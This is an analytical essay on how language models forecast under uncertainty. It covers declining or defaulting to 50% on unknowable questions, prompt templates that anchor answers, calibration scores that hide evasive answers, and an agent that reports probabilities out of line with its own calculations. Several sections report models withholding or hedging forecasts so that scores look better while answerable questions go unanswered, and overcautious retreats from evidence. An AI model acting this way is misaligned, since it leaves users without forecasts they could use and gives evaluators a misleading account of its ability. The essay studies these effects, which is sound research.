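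This result appears to conflict with the claim that the questions were unpredictable, because reversing the models' forecasts would have beaten chance. The small sample is the most likely explanation. There were only 40 cases, and the models' forecasts agreed about 90% of the time, so their errors were far from independent. The models tended to predict that recent price movements would continue, but in this period the movements often reversed. The data are only weak evidence that an indicator panel generally makes forecasts worse than chance.

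Aggarwal also argues that the panel changed the models' actions but hardly changed their beliefs. The average distance of the stated probabilities from 50 rose only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. But the prompt requested a probability only from models that chose to answer, so the first average seems to come from about 30 replies and the second from more than 250, and the models behind them may differ. Requiring a probability in every condition would have allowed a direct comparison. However, a must-answer prompt alone would have hidden the change in willingness to answer, because every reply would have been a number.

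### Which questions are really unknowable

The market questions are fairly close to unknowable in the strict sense. Prices already reflect most public information, so their direction over ten days is hard to predict. The even split of outcomes doesn't prove this by itself, because easy questions can also have evenly split answers. If half the questions asked whether the sun would rise and half asked whether it would snow in the Sahara, the answers would be evenly split, and anyone could get them right.

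Aggarwal repeated the experiment on other subjects, with these results.

| Subject | No data | A little data | Most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency prices in 30 days | 9.4% | 22.6% | 34.7% |
| Sports matches | 4.2% | 29.2% | 36.8% |
| Rain in ten days | 9.1% | 5.6% | 55.7% |

Match results and the weather are partly predictable, like the election and unlike the coin. Favourites win more often than outsiders. The weather panel included a probability of rain from a computer forecast, and such forecasts have some skill ten days ahead. Aggarwal acknowledges that a model shown a 24% chance of rain may have been right to answer about 24%, although the scoring counts that answer as an error. Declining would have meant stating that no analysis could help, even though the panel included a useful one. The weather figures therefore don't measure how often models overreach.

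Dai and colleagues tried to exclude sports, weather and cryptocurrency from their forecasting data because these subjects are hard to model. People who compile forecasting tests also tend to remove questions such as "Daily coinflip", which appear on prediction markets, because a coin flip can't separate good forecasters from poor ones. Coin-flip questions are useful for studying abstention, however, because any forecast other than 50% is an error.

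The words "fair coin" also supply the safe answer. Aggarwal reports that the models were nearly perfect when the prompt labelled the coin as fair, and one replied that "A fair coin has no memory". This shows that they understand the idea when the prompt states it, but not that they would recognise the same unpredictability in a market question. A good test therefore needs unknowable questions whose wording doesn't reveal that they are unknowable.

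### Who committed, and what the others did

The averages hide large differences between models. In the experiment with invented figures, three Claude models accounted for most of the rise in commitment. Whatever the panel showed, four other models never gave a forecast and three nearly always did. The table gives replies from six of the 12 models on cryptocurrency, sports and weather, with the most data.

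| Model | Gave a forecast | Declined | Chose to search | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 13% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71% | 1% | 28% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 17% | 17% | 14% | 53% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11% | 88% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

A model that doesn't commit to an answer hasn't necessarily abstained. Haiku requested a search a third of the time, despite a note in the prompt that no search could reveal the future. Qwen's low rate is mostly due to replies that Aggarwal's software couldn't read. These models almost always answered the questions that the panel did settle, so the differences don't come from a general tendency not to reply.

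The rates also changed with the questions. Haiku never gave a forecast in this set, but it gave one 46% of the time with the full panel of real data in the experiment that also tested invented figures. Opus gave a forecast 86% of the time in this set and 13% of the time with that full panel. The panels differed as well as the questions, so neither set of rates shows how cautious a model is in general.

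Aggarwal also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decline unknowable questions. The 540 training examples were mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained model never gave a forecast on the 40 original market cases with the original choices, even with the full panel. When it saw two prices, it requested a search in 27 of the 40 cases instead of declining.

The training was less reliable when the required format left no room for reasoning. In that format, some versions requested searches instead of refusing, and accuracy on answerable questions fell to between 46% and 78%, from 89% or more in the versions trained on all 540 examples. One version trained on 24 fewer examples gave a forecast with a probability for all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions. The prompts also used different question sets, so Aggarwal can't fully separate the effect of the format from that of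 the subject.

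## Fifty per cent as a safe answer, and apparent calibration

Suppose you ask two people whether a bill will pass in New Zealand this year. One has counted the votes and found parliament evenly split, while the other has never heard of the bill. Both may answer 50%. The first has made a forecast, but the second means "I don't know" and gave a number only because you asked for one.

A question with more than two possible outcomes can show whether someone means 50% as a probability or as "I don't know". Say three candidates are running for mayor, and you ask somebody who knows none of them what chance each one has. If the answer is 50% every time, the forecasts add up to 150%, although only one candidate can win. Someone who meant the first 50% as a probability would have to split the other 50% between the two remaining candidates. The same check works on a model if you ask each question in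 a fresh conversation. It doesn't work on a yes/no question, because 50% for yes and 50% for no add up to 100% under either meaning.

### What people mean by 50%

In *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that people often say 50% in the loose sense of "fifty-fifty", to admit that they don't know rather than to give a numerical probability. This appears in survey data as a spike, with far more answers at 50% than at nearby values. In 2002, Bruine de Bruin and other colleagues proposed ways to estimate how many of the 50% answers are excess and redistribute them over the rest of the scale.

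A spike at 50% shows that some of the answers aren't real estimates, but not which ones. To find out which, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked people for their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then asked whether the number was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. People were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50% than after giving other numbers. This also helped explain why people with less education and weaker number skills answered 50% more often.

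A researcher could ask a model the same follow-up question, but the reply might not be informative, since the models that Dai and colleagues tested were poor at assessing their own forecasts. It would be better to test how the model uses the same information in another task.

### A template that supplies the midpoint

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition, such as structural heart disease. In a separate conversation, they asked for a diagnosis from the same evidence. The probability prompt required an answer of exactly two lines and gave "No: 0.50" and "Yes: 0.50" as the example.

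The example is meant to show the format, but it also supplies a number that a model with no firm estimate can copy while following every instruction. A researcher who later found a spike at 0.50 couldn't tell whether it came from balanced evidence, missing knowledge or the example.

Other versions of the prompt announced a scoring rule, asked for Bayesian reasoning or added a fact about the patient. All of them kept the 0.50 example, so comparing them can't show whether it anchored the forecasts. A simple test would present the same patients with examples of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.80, and with a letter in place of the number. If the average forecast moved with the example, the model would be anchoring on it. If only the count of exact 0.50s changed, the model would be using the example as a fallback. The heart disease cases would suit this test because Yamin and colleagues chose them so that the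 true probabilities ranged roughly evenly from 0 to 1, which means only about a tenth should lie between 45% and 55%.

Templates differ in the values they mention. The prompt in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) defines confidence values of 0, 70 and 100, with 70 meaning "moderately confident". A model that copied the middle value from this prompt would report 70, which looks much more like a considered judgement than 50 does. Changing the example values might therefore only change which number the model gives by default.

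In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), one prompt included three sample forecasts, of 65%, 40% and 55%, each with a few sentences of reasoning. Although all three are fairly close to 50%, the models' forecasts were slightly farther from 50% with the samples (15.4 points on average) than without them (13.4). This is only indirect evidence about anchoring, because the samples also showed the models how to reason about a question. A prompt that only asked for step-by-step reasoning raised the average distance to 17.2 points, so the demonstrated reasoning could have offset a pull toward 50%.

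The diagnosis prompt used by Yamin and colleagues has a related problem in its example reply. The prompt asks whether the model can decide, and then what it would decide if it had to, which resembles the forced-answer method. The example reply is "Can decide: No" followed by "Decision: Yes". A model that copied it would abstain, so researchers would need to vary the example before using this prompt to measure abstention.

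### Testing the number against a decision

Asking for both a probability and a diagnosis tests a model's behaviour in a way that a follow-up question can't. Suppose a model gives 50% for 40 patients and, asked separately, diagnoses heart disease in 20 of them. If ten of the diagnosed patients and ten of the others are ill, the diagnoses add nothing to the forecasts. If 15 of the diagnosed patients and only five of the others are ill, the model could tell the patients apart, but its 50% forecasts left that information out.

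Yamin and colleagues applied a general version of this test at all probabilities. They checked whether a model's decision helped to predict the illness once the model's stated probability was known. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions carried extra information, according to a statistical test.

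How much information the decision added varied widely. In the heart disease task, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced prediction error by 10% to 22%. In several other combinations, the reduction was indistinguishable from zero. Some of the extra information may also reflect random variation in the forecasts. When the researchers repeated the same prompt, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on average. A separate decision can then improve on any single forecast because it provides a second noisy estimate.

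Telling the models that they would be scored by squared error made little difference for three of the four. The probabilities from GPT-5 at both settings and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as when the same prompt was repeated. Llama's changed by about 22 points, compared with 10 between repeats. Under squared error, a forecaster does best on average by reporting its actual belief, so a large change suggests that at least one of Llama's two answers wasn't a stable belief.

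### Where "no idea" falls on the scale

"No idea" belongs near the bottom of a scale of confidence in an answer, but it ends up in the middle of a scale for the probability of an event, where the bottom means that the event certainly won't happen. Evidence about one scale may therefore not apply to the other.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and had them give a confidence figure from 0 to 100 with each answer. The three most common figures made up 78% to 92% of each model's replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. The most common were 90, 95 and 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

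The spike here is near the top of the scale, so the experiment provides no evidence of a retreat to 50%. It does show that models can give a habitual number instead of a graded estimate, even on unusual scales. When the range was 0 to 73, about 71% to 83% of the figures were still multiples of five. When it was 60 to 100, with 60 defined as no confidence, the models still gave figures near the top.

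A confidence scale from 0 to 20 gave better results than the usual 0 to 100. On a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 1 means no available information is lost, GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. All six main models and an older Llama model improved. Calibration error also fell by 0.02 to 0.04 for the six main models, but that improvement is less certain because calibration error depends on how the researcher groups the forecasts.

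Dai and Wang calculated it in two ways for the general-knowledge questions. One used ten groups of equal width, such as 80% to 90%, and the other used groups with equal numbers of replies.

| Model | Scale | Calibration error, equal-width groups | Calibration error, equal-sized groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.051 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.054 | 0.048 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.078 |
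| Llama 4 Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.075 |

The shorter scale seems to reduce calibration error by about a third with equal-width groups, but the difference almost disappears with equal-sized groups. Most of the apparent improvement for these two models therefore comes from the grouping. The shorter scale also separates right and wrong answers better, which is stronger evidence in its favor because it doesn't depend on the groups.

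Unusual ranges could also help to explain 50% answers in forecasting. Suppose a model answers 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the researcher then changes the top of the scale to 73, so that 73 means the event is certain. A model that was choosing the midpoint should now answer 36 or 37. If it still answered 50, which now means about 68%, it would be repeating a familiar number. Dai and Wang didn't test forecasts of events, so it isn't known which answer models would give.

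### What the scores hide

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions about future events. It internally estimates an 80% chance for 60 of the events, and 48 of them happen. It estimates a 55% chance for the other 40, and 22 of them happen. The model is perfectly calibrated if it reports these estimates, but a prompt may lead it to report something else.

| What the model reports | Questions scored | Brier score | Calibration error |
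|---|---|---|---|
| Its beliefs | 100 | 0.195 | 0 |
| 50% on the 40 uncertain questions | 100 | 0.196 | 0.02 |
| "Unknowable" on the 40, which the scorer drops | 60 | 0.160 | 0 |
| 50% on the 40 and on 30 of the confident questions | 100 | 0.223 | 0.11 |

The Brier scores follow from a short formula. If an event has probability p and the model reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

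No forecaster can avoid the first term on the right without better information. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than p. Reporting 50% instead of 55% adds a penalty of 0.05², or 0.0025 per question, while reporting 50% instead of 80% adds 0.3², or 0.09, which is 36 times as much.

In the first case, the Brier score therefore rises by only 0.001, far less than chance variation would produce on 100 questions, although 40% of the replies have become midpoint answers. If the model has many beliefs near 50%, a good Brier score can't rule out that the model is using 50% to avoid answering.

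Dropping the 40 questions has the opposite effect. The Brier score falls from 0.195 to 0.160, apparently a large improvement, although the model's forecasts on the remaining 60 questions are exactly the same. Calibration error stays at zero, so it doesn't reveal the change either. Reporting coverage would reveal it, as would comparing the two prompts only on questions answered under both.

In the last row, both scores get worse. The group of 50% forecasts now contains 70 questions, and 46 of those events happen, or about 66%. The gap is 0.157, and since the group holds 70% of the questions, the calibration error is 0.11. But the calibration error gets worse here only because all the confident forecasts were on the same side of 50%.

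Suppose instead that half of the 60 confident forecasts were 80% and half were 20%, all correctly calibrated. The model now answers 50% on 15 of each kind. Of those 30 events, 12 + 3 = 15 happen, exactly half. The Brier score is still 0.223, but the calibration error is only 0.02, the same as when the model answered 50% on the 40 uncertain questions alone, so the model still looks well calibrated even though it has withheld half of its useful forecasts.

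Moving towards 50% can also improve the Brier score of an overconfident model. If events that a model forecasts at 80% happen only half the time, its score on them is 0.34, and answering 50% would lower that to 0.25. People relying on the forecasts benefit, but the model hasn't become any better at predicting which events will happen.

### Thirty-eight ways to ask for a forecast

Schoenegger and colleagues compared 38 prompts using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 100 yes/no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A plain prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100%, and most of the others added an instruction to it. The table shows a selection. A positive change in the Brier score means the forecasts were less accurate than with the plain prompt.

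| Instruction | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 13.4 points | – |
| Don't be influenced by initial values or assumptions | 11.9 | +0.001 |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| Decline if you can't forecast the question | 14.7 | 0.000 |
| Start from the base rate | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| A tip that shrinks to nothing at 50% | 16.0 | +0.006 |
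| Reason step by step | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Propose five answers, then choose one | 17.5 | +0.033 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, only the last two changes were statistically significant, and both made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis found small gains from three other prompts, including the base-rate one. Distance from 50% doesn't predict accuracy in any simple way. The prompts for step-by-step and Bayesian reasoning both moved forecasts further from 50%, but one improved the score and the other worsened it.

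The warning about overconfidence had almost no effect. It didn't move the forecasts towards 50% or change their accuracy. The tip had a larger effect, moving the average forecast 2.6 percentage points farther from 50%, but this was still small given the tip's terms. The prompt promised $100 for a "perfect forecast (0% or 100%)", falling by $2 per percentage point to nothing at 50%, so always answering 0% or 100% would have maximized the promised tip. GPT-5 mini's response to the announced points in I-CALM was similarly weak.

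With the instruction to decline, models refused about 160 of the 400 forecasts requested, which was 38% of all the refusals in the experiment. The other prompts lost fewer than 2% of their forecasts on average. The remaining forecasts were as accurate as the plain prompt's forecasts on the same questions. Comparing the same questions avoids the false improvement in the worked example, where dropping 40 questions lowered the score, but it doesn't show whether the models withheld the forecasts that would have been worst. Their plain-prompt forecasts on the refused questions could show this, but the analysis excluded any question without a forecast under both prompts.

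The distances allow a rough guess about which questions the models declined. If the instruction left their other forecasts as bold as they were with the plain prompt, the plain-prompt forecasts on the declined questions must have averaged about 11 points from 50%. The models would then have been declining questions on which they had a moderate leaning, along with any true toss-ups.

Some forecasts close to 50% were probably sensible. Forecasts in this range were more common on questions generated from economic, financial and weather data, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher temperature on 15 December than a week earlier. Someone without a weather forecast could hardly do much better than answer 50%. A prompt that moved forecasts away from 50% would help on questions where the model had failed to use relevant knowledge, but do harm on questions like this one.

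A second experiment combined several instructions and added prompts from other researchers, along with the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved accuracy. One, which asked for odds under several imagined conditions, made forecasts less accurate by 0.023. Its forecasts averaged exactly 50% but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the average doesn't show how often a model answers 50%.

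### Searching for a better prompt automatically

Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at Metaculus, let a program search for better forecasting prompts. It started from the prompt that Metaculus uses for its own forecasting bots, generated variations and combined the most successful ones until it had tried 100. Wilson then tested the best few on 230 new questions. The questions were still open, so he scored each forecast against the community's forecast. If c is the community's probability and p is the model's, the score is

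100 × [c(log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c)(log₂(1 − p) + 1)].

A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and matching the community exactly on all 230 questions would have scored 38.8.

| Model | Original prompt | First optimised prompt | Second optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

With the original prompt, GPT-4.1-nano scored lower than it would have by answering 50% every time, although the difference could be chance because the margin of error is about 8 points. Under the scoring formula, if the community's forecast is 70%, a model that also forecasts 70% earns about 12 points, but one that forecasts 99% loses about 100. A few extreme forecasts can therefore outweigh many good ones, and making a model's forecasts less extreme may raise its score a lot.

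The second optimised prompt did more than move GPT-4.1-nano's forecasts to 50%, because always answering 50% can't score above 0. But a model could score 11.7 without knowing much about the individual questions. If the community's forecasts averaged 30%, a model that always answered 30% would score about 12. Wilson doesn't report that average or the distribution of the model's forecasts, so the gain could come from better judgement, fewer extreme answers or a better estimate of the overall base rate.

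Scoring against the community also makes 50% the best-scoring answer whenever the community is at 50%, even if a better-informed forecaster would answer differently. Wilson acknowledges that the method penalises a model for improving on the community.

The same wording affected models differently. The prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 also helped GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, which are from the same company, but lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 also refused one Metaculus question under some prompts and answered it under others.

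### Second-hand news and several answers at once

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how framing and answer format affect the way models revise a probability. Jhang used 240 everyday situations, each with one new fact that strengthened a conclusion and one that weakened it. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make that less likely. Models were asked for probabilities before and after the new fact in separate requests. The main tests covered 15 set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

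In all 15 set-ups, the models revised their probabilities in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. The prompt introduced the new fact with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 set-ups, the second wording clearly reduced the revision, by 2 to 9 points. That may be reasonable, since an unnamed person could be wrong. But in some set-ups the models also moved in the wrong direction more often, which distrust of the source alone wouldn't explain.

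Jhang also compared asking for one probability with asking for five weighted probabilities, which the analysis then averaged. Asking for five reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale in every set-up, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. Averaging explains part of this reduction. An average of five estimates can be 100% only if every estimate that carries weight is 100%, so averaging removes extreme answers even when most of the individual estimates are extreme.

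The averages also tended to respond less to new facts, by up to 13.7 points. In 14 of the 15 set-ups, the single estimate with the highest weight moved more than the weighted average. Much of the apparent caution came from the averaging, but a researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that the format had made the models more cautious. The situations have no known true probabilities, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better calibrated.

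Models may not generally favour probabilities near 50%. Jhang also cites Kamath and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models rarely gave mid-range probabilities for everyday inferences, whereas people's answers were more graded. Those questions are more like tests of common sense than forecasts of elections or prices, and this difference may explain why many of the forecasts that Schoenegger and colleagues collected were close to 50%.

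### Agents that retreat from their own calculations

A model can also make a useful calculation and then report a probability that doesn't fit it. Schwarz (2026), in *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident*, describes four cases from a test that the company FutureSearch ran. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the worst forecasts by an agent that was built on Claude Opus 4.6 and researched each question before answering.

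One question was whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York City's 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general-election turnout had historically been 1.22 times primary turnout. It multiplied the two to get 1.34 million, but called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the chance at 25%. In the election, more than 2 million people voted.

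Turnout would miss the threshold if the ratio fell only slightly, from 1.22 to below 1.18, so a forecast of 90% would have been hard to justify from this evidence alone. But doubt about the ratio is a reason to move towards 50%, and the agent went well past that, to 25%. To justify that forecast, it needed a reason to expect the ratio to be lower than usual. Instability alone was not such a reason, because it could raise the ratio as easily as lower it.

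In two other cases, the agent described how an event could happen and then gave it a low probability. It forecast an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without an American veto, and a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct contact. Both events happened. In the fourth case, the agent was instead overconfident that a change would happen. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall as far as the question required, but the peso fell by less.

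In the three cases of apparent underconfidence, the agent moved towards "No" rather than answering 50%. Schwarz compares this to the forecasters' saying that "things don't happen". A count of 50% answers would miss this shift, and a measure such as distance from the midpoint would record the low forecasts as confident.

The cases can't show how common the problem is, because the reviewers started from the agent's worst forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 100 events a 10% chance will see about ten of them happen, and each of those ten may seem to have an obvious explanation in hindsight. Testing for excessive caution requires all the forecasts at a given probability, including those where the event didn't happen.

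Schwarz suggests that training against overconfidence may have made the model reluctant to state strong conclusions. Prompt wording is another possible cause. The original prompt in the Metaculus experiment includes the statement that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". An agent with that instruction might lower the probability it gives to a change even after finding good evidence that the change will happen. Schwarz didn't vary the agent's instructions, so his cases can't distinguish between the two explanations.

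The results from Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that a single line of caution has a limited effect, at least on models from 2024. The warning about overconfidence left the average forecast almost unchanged, and the base-rate instruction lowered it only from 45% to 43%. Both effects are far too small to explain a forecast of 8%. But those models had no research to discount, and a newer agent might apply such an instruction much more strongly after reading several articles. In Wilson's results, the same prompt helped some models and harmed others, so the effects of the prompt and the model probably don't simply add up.

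An experimenter could keep the agent's research and calculation fixed and change only the final request. One version would tell the model to favour the status quo, one would omit that instruction, and one would first ask for the probability that the calculation implies. If the forecast on the New York election rose without the status-quo instruction, the wording would be at least partly responsible. If Opus still answered 25% while other models given the same notes answered 55% or 60%, the move away from the calculated probability would more likely come from Opus itself.
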